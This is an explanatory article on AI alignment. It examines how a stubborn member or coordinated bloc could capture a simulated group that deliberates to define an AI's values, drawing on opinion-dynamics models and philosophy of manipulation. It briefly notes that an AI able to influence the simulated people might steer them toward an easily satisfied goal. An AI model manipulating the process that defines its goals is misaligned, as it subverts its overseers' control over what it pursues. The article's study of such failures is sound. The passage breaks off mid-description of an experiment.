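# How one member or a bloc can take over a simulated group that deliberates about values

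## Why would a definition of human values include a simulated group?

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Its followers describe a procedure whose outcome would be the right values and make that outcome the AI's goal, instead of trying to write human values down themselves. The procedure is usually some kind of reflection. In the example from the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Indirect normativity*, the AI should pursue whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

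If the idea works, it is because people can define something exactly without being able to compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay that is mostly critical of the approach, compares this to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but is much harder to find. An AI that is good at mathematical guesswork might still work out a lot about that number.

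A value specification is a formal definition of what an AI should pursue. Some procedures for producing its content start with one person thinking alone, but in practice they tend to end up with many people thinking together. These modelled people form a simulated group (language models could stand in for them), and the values they produce depend on how they treat each other. Capture happens when one member, or a bloc of members who coordinate, determines the group's output by means that the members would not endorse as a way of settling the question.

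Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a value specification of this kind. The evidence on capture comes from formal models, human groups and committees of language models. The proposals themselves have only been argued over, often in forum threads between a proposal's author and its critics.

### Christiano's 2012 proposal

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Paul Christiano, 2012) proposes a precisely defined goal for an AI. Christiano believed it was the first such goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. When he announced the work on the forum LessWrong, in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets people state precise objections.

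The definition combines a model of a person with an idealized computer. The model, H, is a mathematical description of one particular human brain. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, designers would record high-resolution data about a real person and define H as the simplest system that matches the data. The computer, T, has unlimited power. The definition gives H access to T and lets the modelled person think for as long as the task takes. The person then returns a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. That number can express a system of values because the person may define it through a computation that depends on what the AI does, so that some conduct raises it and other conduct lowers it.

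The AI only has to reason about how this simulation would probably turn out, much as a reader can now, and does not have to run it. Christiano argued that an AI able to follow human reasoning would know to avoid anything that humans already suspect would score badly, such as torture. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out a gap in this argument. Suppose the designers gave the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short scrambled fingerprint, and defined H by a brute-force search for the data that fit it. The goal would be the same, and humans could still say that torture probably scores badly, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. So one cannot simply assume that the AI can reason in every way humans can.

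The definition names one person, but that person could create a group. When a reader objected that a century alone in a box would leave anyone resentful or mentally ill, Christiano answered that the modelled person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building a very pleasant place to work. Another early step, he said, would be to create a community to work with, made up of emulations of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. *Superintelligence 21* includes the ability to create virtual copies in its one-sentence account of the proposal. A contemporary critic, in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, interpreted the scheme as handing the job of working out human values to a group of human uploads, or people running as software.

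That reading seems fair, and it means that a designer who specifies one person gets a group anyway, with the first person deciding who joins and on what terms. Another participant in the thread objected that the founder would have to keep a society of emulated people productive and stop its values from drifting, while also keeping their own values steady, and judged this far too hard for one person. Someone else said the process might behave chaotically, since early choices about the environment shape later ones. Neither objector had capture in mind, but both points bear on it, since whoever controls T at the start could decide who has a say long afterwards.

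Christiano's view of the proposal changed over the years. In a reply under *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum question about what to call the proposal, he separated two ideas in the 2012 post. The first was to model a boxed human from recorded inputs and outputs, which he thought later work had mostly superseded. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was to extrapolate a person's values by seeing what the person would actually do in a favourable environment. He called this "explicit" extrapolation. The problem with groups comes from this second idea, so better techniques for modelling a brain would not solve it.

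### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, developed a later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI, pronounced "quashy"). It replaces the brain model with a way of pointing at a real person at a real moment. In the version told as a story about a user named Cindy, it runs like this:

1. A program on Cindy's computer collects a gigabyte of random data, for instance from her webcam, and displays it to her. This blob of data is the "question".
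2. Over a fixed interval Cindy produces a second blob, the "answer". The two blobs serve as coordinates. Practically nothing else in history contains that exact data, so a formula that mentions them picks out this user, in this room, during this interval.
3. The AI's goal refers to a counterfactual, a way the world could have gone but did not. Suppose that in place of the random data Cindy had found the words "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. The AI must maximize whichever utility function Cindy's answer would then have defined.
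4. This counterfactual Cindy does not have to finish the job in one interval. Her answer may be a mathematical expression that contains a new question, such as her notes so far with a request to continue. A second Cindy then starts the same interval afresh, reads the notes, makes a little progress and passes the work on. Calls of this kind can nest to any depth.

As in Christiano's proposal, the AI makes informed guesses about the outcome and refines them as it learns more about Cindy. In Leake's later, longer explanation, the humans decide on a function that scores the AI's actions directly. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* presents the mathematics, with what they believe are most of the critical details filled in.

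A long chain of Cindys in QACI is already an unusual kind of group, even though the scheme appears to involve only one person. Its members never meet, each remembers nothing of the earlier intervals, and everything they know about their predecessors has to fit into a gigabyte of notes. In the simplest chain, the Cindy who returns a finished function instead of another question decides for everyone before her.

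A commenter on the scheme thought that putting the whole alignment research community in the interval for six months would be more likely to work than one person for a few hours, but would amplify other problems. The same commenter worried about rare accidents. Millions of calls down the chain, Cindy, the person in the interval, might be hit by a truck while out for a walk, or she might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI would take the garbled text as its instructions. If a call goes wrong once in a million times, a chain of a million calls has about a 63 percent chance of going wrong. The scheme's author replied that each step could put slightly different questions to a thousand Cindys and filter out garbled replies, which may handle accidents like the spilled coffee. The author had no answer to the possibility that strange ideas might spread through the whole population of Cindys,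 but thought it unlikely enough for the plan to stay promising.

### The case for more than one person

A definition of human values could avoid the trouble groups bring by simulating one good person alone. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a short defence of plans like QACI, holds that designers do not need to know human values and only need to point at them strongly, because a sufficiently capable AI will work out the rest. One person's brain is a convenient thing to point at, so defenders of formal goals can use this argument to justify leaving out the group.

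A commenter under that post doubted that a single brain contains the right thing to point an AI at. The commenter argued that a person's values may depend on circumstances, so someone living in an ordinary society would have different values if given control of the universe, and has no particular reason to trust that second self. Mao Zedong's earlier, idealistic self, for example, should not have trusted the later one. The commenter recommended working on the rules and norms of discussion, designing a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and pointing the AI at that process, because any individual's private reflection might turn out mistaken, selfish or skewed.

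A defender of the post answered, with about 60 percent confidence, that nearly everyone would converge on nearly the same values given enough rationality and a good enough decision theory. If so, the choice of person hardly matters, and a group adds risk for little gain. The defender conceded that the choice matters enormously if people would not converge, but took some comfort in the likely candidates being alignment researchers, a strongly self-selected group with altruistic and cosmopolitan values. The commenter replied that people could have said the same of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor, before his disaster. Even if the 60 percent estimate is accurate, there is a 40 percent chance that the AI ends up with one person's idiosyncrasies.

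The same doubt applies to small hand-picked groups. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they had thought longer and knew more. A participant in one discussion of it suggested that a single trustworthy person or group would suffice as the starting point. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai asked how we could know that extrapolation would not corrupt the chosen people's values, and how we could know that their real values are highly altruistic in the first place. Both seem hard to know, and Dai thought it might be even harder to convince others. A larger and more varied group helps with selfishness, since other members can oppose a selfish one, but it helps much less with corruption, since long reflection could corrupt the whole group together.

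People may also be reluctant to accept a definition based on one person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls the choice of one brain extremely controversial and suggests, as one possible solution, simulating many brains or even all of them and looking for some sort of consensus. The essay also objects that small design choices carry ethical weight, such as whether the modelled person should feel hunger. Hungry people think worse and give less, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what grounds empathy. A group still requires such choices and introduces new ones, such as who speaks first and what counts as consensus.

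Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, stated the dilemma most directly. His list of known ways for indirect normativity to fail included social pressures going bad in the ideal environment and the people in it becoming very twisted in ways nobody can yet predict. He also doubted that idealized versions of other people would notice every problem he had noticed, and he did not think he was special in this respect, so a good scheme would need a huge number of different people. But he added that including so many people raises the chance that the scheme fails through its social dynamics, unless somebody designs it carefully beforehand.

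The standard reply to Armstrong is to leave the problem to the people inside the simulation. They are at least as able as anyone today to foresee that a discussion might go wrong, and they could isolate part of the process and study it from outside, so they would prevent any failure that people can anticipate now. Armstrong answered that they might see the problem too late, after they had already altered themselves. The reply is somewhat persuasive for most kinds of error but seems weak for capture, because the remedy depends on members who can still recognize the problem and still have the standing to act on it. A member or bloc that has captured the group has already won over or shut out those members.

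### Two stages at which a group can go wrong

The group first deliberates and then returns an answer, and we can separate these two steps with some notation. Suppose the group has n members, and let xᵢ(t) be member i's view after t rounds of discussion. The initial views are then x₁(0), …, xₙ(0).

In the discussion stage, members respond to what they hear, so member i's next view, xᵢ(t+1), is a function of all the views and arguments at round t. Members may change their views because someone gave them a better reason, which is the purpose of discussion, so a change alone is not a sign of capture.

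In the aggregation stage, after T rounds, an aggregation rule A turns the final views into one output:

U = A(x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is short for xᵢ(T).

The rule might be an average, a majority vote or a bargain. It is applied to what the members report, and a member may report something other than xᵢ.

Fixing one stage does not generally fix the other. Nearly every plausible rule respects unanimity, meaning that if all the members report the same value c, the output is c. So if one member has used illegitimate means to persuade all the others to report c, any such rule still outputs c. Even after a perfectly fair discussion, members may still honestly disagree, and then the output depends on the rule A.

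Christiano's proposal does not specify A, so the founder and the community would have to invent their own rule. They would also need a rule for choosing it.

### How this differs from an ordinary committee

Committees have always had both problems, but the harm has been survivable, partly because their decisions are rarely permanent. A parliament can repeal a law, and a board can dismiss the chairman it appointed last year. A simulated group returns only one output. As one participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out, nobody can stop the AI afterwards, and it will go on optimizing for what the group returned.

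The second difference is that real committees meet for hours, while the simulated people might deliberate for centuries or longer. Christiano's approach lets reflection run until one can expect it to have converged adequately. Long deliberation gives people time to find good arguments and reject bad ones, but it also lets small advantages add up. A slight edge in stamina or fluency that is harmless over an afternoon might eventually decide the outcome. The group would also converge if one member wore the others down, so convergence alone is not proof that the better arguments prevailed.

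Nothing from outside corrects the group, either, and this is deliberate. If the AI could influence the simulated people, it might steer them towards a goal that is easy to satisfy, so a participant in the 2012 discussion argued that the program should take no input and return its output blindly, as a kind of AI box in reverse. Leake adopts the same safeguard for QACI, where the program is deterministic and ignores all input, so the AI cannot change the true result. The safeguard also means that the group has no press, no courts and no newcomers who find the prevailing opinion odd, unless the simulation supplies them.

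The last difference helps the designer. No one controls who talks privately to whom in a human committee, but the designer of a simulation can control all communication, including who hears what, in what order, under which name, and with what memory of earlier rounds. The designer can also rerun the same deliberation with one thing changed. Christiano's version gives much of this control to the first modelled person, but other designers don't have to.

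### Nine members and one number

To illustrate the failures, suppose nine simulated members must produce one number from 0 to 100 for how much weight the AI gives to animal welfare, where 0 means none and 100 means as much as human welfare. Before discussion, their views are 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90. If nobody changes position and everyone reports honestly, averaging their views gives 40 and taking the median, or middle view, gives 30, so the choice of rule alone changes the result by ten points.

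The discussion can go wrong in several ways. A stubborn member influences others but gives little or no weight to their views. If the member at 90 never moves and the other eight each keep giving that view a little weight, all nine can end up at 90. Several stubborn members with the same position form a committed minority, as the two members at 10 would if they never gave way and kept repeating their case until the others tired of resisting. The group may also have a persuasion asymmetry, a difference in members' power to change minds that does not come from having better reasons. For example, the member at 80 might be persuasive because they are the most fluent and least hesitant speaker.

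Blocs matter at both stages because members can coordinate their arguments as well as their votes. If the five lowest of nine members agree to report 20, the median is 20 whatever the other four report.

Aggregation can fail even when members have discussed the matter fairly. In strategic voting, a member misreports their view to get a result they prefer. Under the averaging rule, if the members at 60, 80 and 90 all report 100, the output rises from 40 to about 48, which all three prefer. A bargaining rule can instead be exploited through its disagreement point, the outcome that takes effect if bargaining fails. Suppose all nine members must agree, and the weight is 0 if they do not. A member at 10 who cares only about how close the output is to 10 would prefer 0 to anything above 20, so the others can get at most 20, however many of them want more.

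## When is one member's influence a failure rather than good persuasion?

In the film *12 Angry Men* (1957), a jury has to decide whether an 18-year-old murdered his father. The verdict must be unanimous, and a guilty verdict means the electric chair. On the first vote eleven jurors favour conviction and only Juror 8 does not. He starts questioning the evidence, other jurors begin to find faults in it themselves, and by the end all twelve vote to acquit. (Researchers have since restaged the film with language models as jurors, an experiment that the next section covers.)

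The filmmakers clearly meant Juror 8 to be right, yet the verdict depends on him. If the other eleven jurors' starting views are held fixed, the jury convicts within minutes when he starts out sure of the defendant's guilt and acquits when he starts out doubtful. In the earlier notation, the output U depends entirely on x₈(0). A definition of capture based on influence alone would therefore count his persuasion as capture, along with that of anyone else who talked a group out of a mistake.

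This is why capture also requires means that the members would not endorse. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which means those are.

People who have watched all of *12 Angry Men* still disagree about whether the jury reached the right verdict. The legal scholar Michael Asimow argued in 2007 that it didn't, because the circumstantial evidence was enough to convict even without the two eyewitnesses. Sonia Sotomayor, the US Supreme Court justice, has said that the film influenced her decision to go into law, but as a lower-court judge she sometimes told juries not to follow its example. Juror 8 produces a knife like the murder weapon, and outside research of that kind would cause a mistrial in a real court. Answers to questions about values are even harder to check against the facts, so a designer has to look at how the members came to agree rather than whether they reached the right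 answer.

### Why persuasion belongs to both deliberation and competition

Christiano discussed this problem in a later essay about keeping deliberation separate from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning about the world and from each other, and resolving their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It favours the ideologies that spread best, so he didn't want people's conclusions to depend on who is winning. In his example, Alice and Bob could let AI systems compete for them and keep them safe while they think. A simulated group is an extreme case of this separation because all the competition stays outside it.

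Good persuasion can't be cleanly separated from manipulation. Two members, Alice and Bob, need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, and because hearing a view from someone who takes it seriously is a good way to evaluate it. But the same conversations give each a motive to filter what they say, mislead the other, and play on the other's fears and biases. They may also race to become smarter so they can manipulate each other, even if both would prefer to go slowly. A larger community offers more ways to manipulate people, such as exploiting its norms or competing for its attention.

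Christiano had no fully satisfactory answer. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they would not learn from each other, and either might have become an adversary by the time they met again. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. He expected anyone disadvantaged by such an arrangement to resist it, such as people whose positions sound best in a shouting match.

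Too much suspicion also does harm. A jury that treated every persuasive juror as a threat would have convicted on the first vote. One reader of the essay worried that persuasion might become so powerful that people could no longer tell whether others were arguing in good faith. In that case, small groups whose members already trusted each other could still deliberate, but they could not pass on what they learned to anyone else.

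### How much bad deliberation might cost

In the comments, Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly, for example because they are persuaded by bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Dai thought it was easily more than 50 percent. Christiano guessed about 10 percent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10 percent from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but do little about most of the hard ones.

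Both figures are guesses, and they cover every way individuals or groups can reason badly, so they aren't estimates of capture. The disagreement behind them is mostly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random. People use beliefs partly as signals, as they use clothes, so their beliefs may change as fashions do. Dai also thought a serious decline was already under way, and mentioned acquaintances who had become certain that fraud decided an American election and whom no argument could move.

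Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread permanent decline, and that threats of violence or insecure property are essential to many scenarios in which societies slide backwards. His main worry about the easy failures was that people would gain the ability to lock in a poor view, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Dai then asked why he seemed so sure that almost everyone would eventually "snap out of" bad ideas, and how. That question is especially difficult for a simulated group, because its output is a binding commitment. Although Christiano was much more optimistic than Dai, he still rated the losses from bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment.

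He also accepted that competition checks bad ideas. A community that reasons badly normally loses ground to people with more accurate views, and careless people lose ground to careful ones. If competition stops, the only remedy may be to wait for the people in error to correct themselves. A sealed group lacks this check, because if one member convinces the others of something false, there is no rival who can gain ground by having more accurate views.

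How much a group loses by deliberating without outside competition depends on the kind of mistake it makes. False beliefs about engineering fairly reliably put a society at a competitive disadvantage, but a society can lose a war without its ethics being wrong, and competition also favors skilled manipulators. Christiano suggested that careful deliberators could replace part of this safeguard by looking for choices that would make them lose to outside competitors and asking whether they endorse those choices anyway. He feared that most people are not careful enough to do this unaided.

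### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that distinguishes it from rational persuasion. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason, and each runs into counterexamples.

Manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, but each definition leaves out some cases. The first, on which the influence perhaps works by staying hidden, fits subliminal advertising but not guilt trips and nagging, which are hard not to notice. Widening it to all non-rational influence would wrongly include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Trickery means getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does to Othello, but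 peer pressure need not involve deceit. The pressure definition covers a patient who takes a drug mainly to avoid upsetting the doctor, but it leaves out trickery. A long deliberation leaves room for all of these kinds of influence. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. This is a particular danger if the members talk for centuries.

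A skilled manipulator may do none of this. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that a person can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one case, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. They spend the two months earning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and true, easily checked claims, but have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Every reason they gave you was good, but if you later found the plan in their journal, you could fairly say they had been manipulating you. In another case, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, wins, and then carries out an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose.

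Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and a good reason often works best. Michael Klenk, another philosopher, similarly holds that manipulators don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. If they are right, the fault lies partly in the influencer's attitude, which even a complete transcript of the discussion might not show.

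A designer may not need a definition of manipulation, only specific features to test for. Anne Barnhill, also cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, and to ask whether that kind of influence is a problem.

### Four tests of capture

One could count a member's influence as legitimate if it passes tests such as these:

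- Speaker test: the argument would work as well in another member's mouth.
- Durability test: the change of mind survives time and informed rebuttal.
- Earlier-selves test: the members as they were before the discussion would endorse the change.
- Order test: the outcome does not depend on who spoke first.

A designer might be able to carry out these tests by rerunning the simulated deliberation, which a later section examines. But even with perfect reruns, each test can wrongly flag an honest dissenter as a manipulator or miss a real one.

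The speaker test is aimed at charm and status, but it also penalizes knowledge. Juror 5 grew up in a violent slum and explains that people who know switchblades thrust them upwards, which does not fit the downward wound. His claim carries weight because he has seen such knives used, and it would rightly carry less coming from the stockbroker. *A Theory of Deliberation as Interactive Reasoning* (Minozzi, Neblo and Siegel, 2010) presents a computer model in which the speaker also matters, even though the model is meant as a baseline for ideal deliberation. Each simulated participant keeps a reliability score for every other participant. When someone makes a claim, listeners adjust their confidence in it according to the speaker's score, and adjust the score according to how far they already believed the claim. The same claim therefore has different effects depending on who makes it, although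 the rules require everyone to be sincere. Gorin's patient liar could exploit these scores by building up a high score with true claims and then using it to persuade listeners of one false claim.

The speaker test misses the kind of filtering that Christiano worried about, because a one-sided selection of true facts can be just as misleading no matter who presents it.

The result of the durability test depends on when the test ends. Juror 12 changes his vote to not guilty, but he goes back to guilty after Juror 4 insists that the testimony of a woman who saw the killing is beyond dispute. He changes again only after Juror 9 realizes that the woman normally wore glasses and would not have had them on in bed. A test that ended before this last change would have counted against Juror 8.

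Waiting longer helps an honest dissenter, but bad views can last too. In one run of a model by Minozzi and colleagues, three simulated participants discussed for 100 rounds whether a defendant was guilty. On a scale where positive numbers mean belief in guilt, they started at +0.9, −0.5 and −0.7 and finished at +1.0, −1.0 and −1.0. All three became more certain, though they could not all be right, so a firm view need not be well founded. Minozzi and colleagues used this single run, with random starting beliefs, only to show that such a model can work, so it doesn't show how often discussion has this effect.

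The earlier-selves test addresses an ambiguity in the definition of capture by asking members what changes they would endorse before the discussion starts, since members already under someone's influence may endorse anything. But Juror 10, who rants about people from slums, would probably have rejected beforehand any change that ended in acquittal. Giving earlier selves like his a veto would prevent a prejudiced group from learning. A better version would ask earlier selves to approve the method of persuasion without telling them the conclusion. Even Juror 10 might agree in advance that jurors should check whether a witness could see.

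That version still fails to flag Gorin's presidential candidate, who changes nobody's mind about the environment. In the earlier example of nine members choosing a weight for animal welfare, the member at 90 could argue well for everyone else's favourite causes until the others trusted that member to write up the result, and then write 90. The others' earlier selves would approve of every argument, so tests that assess only changes of mind cannot detect this kind of influence.

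Speaking order can matter even when nobody dominates. Juror 9 works out the point about the glasses after watching Juror 4 take off his own and rub the marks on his nose. If the discussion had gone in a different order, that moment might never have come and the jury might have convicted. The order test would therefore count the acquittal as a failure, even though it rested on a good observation. The test requires U(π) = U(π′) for any two speaking orders π and π′. Complete capture passes this test, because the stubborn member at 90 would win whoever spoke first.

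Several tests together would catch more cases, since a member who wins by repetition may pass the order test but would probably fail the earlier-selves test. A member who shares only selected true facts could still pass all four if nobody else knows the facts left out. Another check would be to change the evidence and see whether the member's position changes with it. Juror 8 would presumably have been less doubtful if the murder weapon had been one of a kind, whereas a manipulator would have looked for another argument. This check comes closer to testing the attitude that Gorin and Klenk describe, but a manipulator who expected it could pretend to be open-minded.

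### Habermas's ideal and the problem of a neutral standard

The tests rely on some idea of what a good reason is. The best-known attempt to describe a discussion governed only by good reasons comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists a representative sample of his rules. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and no internal or external coercion may prevent them. The rules are meant to exclude every persuasive force except the "unforced force of the better argument". Habermas (1998) wrote in *Communicative Ethics* that to test a moral norm, each participant must also adopt the perspective of all the others and examine whether everyone could will the norm.

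On this view, one juror may legitimately persuade the other eleven, as long as the arguments are what change their minds. A simulation could come closer to the ideal than any parliament, because its designer could guarantee equal speaking time and prevent threats. But participants must also be free of deception and self-deception, which rules about speaking cannot guarantee. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that no one can ever certify that a real discussion meets such conditions. People may treat an outcome as reasonable only if they look for obvious exclusion, suppressed arguments, manipulation and the like, and find none.

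A deeper objection is that the group has no neutral standard for deciding which argument is better. An outsider can check whether debaters followed the formal rules, but according to the same older entry, the participants themselves must judge how severely they have tested a claim. When a debate mixes different kinds of question, as political debates do, people may also disagree about what makes an argument convincing, and Habermas rejects the idea of a higher-level discussion that would settle this. In Minozzi and colleagues' simulation, participants have no common standard either, since each judges a reason by their own web of beliefs.

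A member could exploit this by changing the standards first. Suppose the member at 10 persuades the others that intuitions about animal suffering are not evidence. Every later argument for a low number is then better by standards the group now accepts, and the members can honestly report that they followed the better argument. A designer could prevent this by fixing the standards in advance, but then the designer's own views would help decide the outcome, which indirect normativity is meant to avoid. Using the members' original standards brings back the problem of Juror 10. Threats, exclusion and outright lies are easier to deal with, because people who disagree about what makes a good argument can usually agree to forbid them.

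## How can one stubborn member move everyone else?

A member who never changes their mind can bring a whole group round to their view without being especially convincing, as long as the others keep giving that view a little weight each time they reconsider their own. This result comes from opinion dynamics, which uses simple mathematical models to study how people's views change as they hear from one another. Experiments with people and with language models partly support it, but in some of them stubbornness instead prevents the group from reaching any decision.

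### Repeated averaging

The standard starting point is the DeGroot model. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks*, trace it to a social psychologist, French, who wanted to measure social power, and to Morris DeGroot, who proposed it as a way for experts to combine their probability estimates. In each round every member replaces their view with a weighted average of all the current views, including their own:

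xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j's view. No weight is negative, and each member's weights add up to 1.

If nobody is stubborn and everyone can hear everyone else, directly or through others, the views normally settle on a single weighted average of the starting views. A member's social power is the weight of their starting view in that average. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, three people are linked in a row, and each gives equal weight to every view they can hear, including their own. The person in the middle has 3/7 of the power and the other two have 2/7 each, so a good position helps, but everyone's starting view still counts.

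A single stubborn member ends up with all the power. Suppose eight open members start at 20 on the animal-welfare scale, and a ninth is fixed at 100. Each open member puts weight 0.1 on the fixed member and divides the other 0.9 among the open ones. The eight hold the same view, x, so they move together:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1 × 100

The gap between the eight members and the fixed member shrinks by a tenth each round, so after t rounds it is 80 × 0.9ᵗ. The eight are at 28 after one round and at about 72 after ten. After 22 rounds the gap is below 8, and it continues towards zero. The eight agreed with one another and still gave up their view, although nothing in the model represents a good argument for doing so.

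The open members don't have to start in the same place. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) separates the stubborn member's view, s, from the list of the other members' views, y, which gives

y(t+1) = rs + Qy(t)

where r contains the weights that open members give the stubborn one, and Q contains the weights they give each other and themselves. Because each member's weights add up to 1, subtracting s from every view leaves

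y(t+1) − s = Q(y(t) − s)

If every open member gives the stubborn one a weight of at least 0.1, each row of Q adds up to at most 0.9, and the largest gap between an open member's view and the stubborn one's shrinks by at least a tenth per round. In the earlier group of nine, whose views ran from 10 to 90, a stubborn member at 90 would bring everyone within 8 points of 90 in 22 rounds. Members who never listen to the stubborn one directly also follow, but more slowly, if they listen to someone who does.

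Giving the stubborn member less weight only delays this. With a weight of 0.01, the gap takes 230 rounds to fall below 8, and with 0.001 it takes about 2,300. A weight of 0.001 would have no noticeable effect in an afternoon's meeting, but simulated people who deliberate for centuries could easily get through 2,300 rounds.

### Members who stay attached to their starting views

Most people don't let go of their original opinion so completely. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from the 1990s, allows for this by mixing some of each member's starting view back in every round. If a is the strength of the attachment, then

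xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − a)[wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)] + a·xᵢ(0)

With a = 0 this is the DeGroot model again, and with a = 1 the member never moves. Let the eight open members have an attachment of 10 percent. Their shared view now follows

x(t+1) = 0.9[0.9x(t) + 10] + 0.1 × 20 = 0.81x(t) + 11

It stops changing when x = 0.81x + 11, which gives x = 11/0.19, or about 58. The group gets within half a point of 58 in 22 rounds and stays there.

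A second stubborn member also limits the first one's influence. If we remove the attachment and add a tenth member fixed at 20, and each open member gives each fixed member a weight of 0.1, the open members settle at 60, the solution to x = 0.8x + 10 + 2.

| Who is fixed | Attachment of the eight open members | Where the open members settle |
|---|---|---|
| One member at 100 | none | 100 |
| One member at 100 | 1 percent | 93 |
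| One member at 100 | 10 percent | 58 |
| One member at 100 | 50 percent | 27 |
| One at 100 and one at 20 | none | 60 |

One person in nine has still almost tripled the median, from 20 to 58, and an aggregation rule that takes the median would pass that shift on to the AI. The last row, with two stubborn members, may be worse than it looks, because the eight open members would settle at 60 wherever they had started. As Proskurnikov and Tempo explain, when open members listen to several stubborn ones, the stubborn members' views alone determine the final result.

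Without attachment, a designer who reduces the stubborn member's weight only slows the group's move to that member's view. With an attachment of 10 percent, reducing the weight also changes the final view, and halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 moves that view from 58 to about 45.

### What happens over a very long deliberation

Whether extra time is dangerous depends mostly on whether members stay attached to their initial views. If they do, the group soon reaches a compromise and stays there. If their attachment fades, the group drifts towards the DeGroot result, and a designer who waits for the members to converge gives the stubborn member time to move the others to its position.

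An experiment with language models suggests that memory affects whether a group keeps its disagreements. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that have an explicit numerical belief and an adjustable level of stubbornness. With stubborn camps at the two extremes and more persuadable agents between them, the final beliefs closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions when agents could forget. Without forgetting, the same population reached near-consensus, presumably because the accumulated messages outweighed everyone's starting belief. Simulated people with perfect records of the discussion could also converge this way if they treat repetitions of an argument as new evidence.

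QACI, in which a user's answer can include notes for a fresh copy of the same user, partly avoids this problem. Each new copy starts with the original person's views, so attachment to those views can't wear away, but the notes can still become more one-sided with each step.

Lasting attachment also has a drawback, because it protects prejudices as well as considered views. The bigoted juror in *12 Angry Men* would keep pulling the verdict towards his prejudice for as long as the jury sat. None of these equations contains a term for reasons, so a member who holds firm because the evidence is good looks the same in them as one who is merely obstinate. The equations can therefore show how a stubborn member could move a group, but not that the movement was capture.

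### How large a committed minority has to be

A stubborn member with allies is part of a committed minority. Much of the research on committed minorities is about how many allies it takes to move everyone else. This research mostly uses the naming game, in which members choose between separate options instead of moving along a scale.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a version with two opinions, A and B. A member can hold A, B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion they hold to a random listener. If the listener holds that opinion, both keep it and drop any other. If not, the listener adds it. A member who holds only B therefore needs at least two encounters to switch to holding only A. The committed members hold A and never change, and everyone else starts with B.

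In a very large group where anyone can talk to anyone, the outcome changes abruptly when the share of committed members reaches about 10 percent. Above this threshold, everyone adopts A in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, most members stay with B for a time that grows exponentially with the group's size.

Even below the threshold, a finite group will eventually have a long enough run of chance conversions that everyone holds A, and then nobody is left to bring B back. In a country of millions this might take too long to matter, but a small simulated group with no deadline has much less protection. In a group of nine, one committed member is already 11 percent, although a threshold calculated for very large groups applies only loosely to nine people.

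The 10 percent figure also depends on the model's details. Andrea Baronchelli's primer *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range from 10 to 40 percent when individuals differ in how committed they are. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), members talk in groups as well as in pairs, and in one simulation a single committed member converted a population of 327. That run was illustrative and its settings helped the minority, so it shows that such a takeover is possible in the model but is little evidence of how often to expect one.

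Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added varying numbers of confederates who always used a different name.

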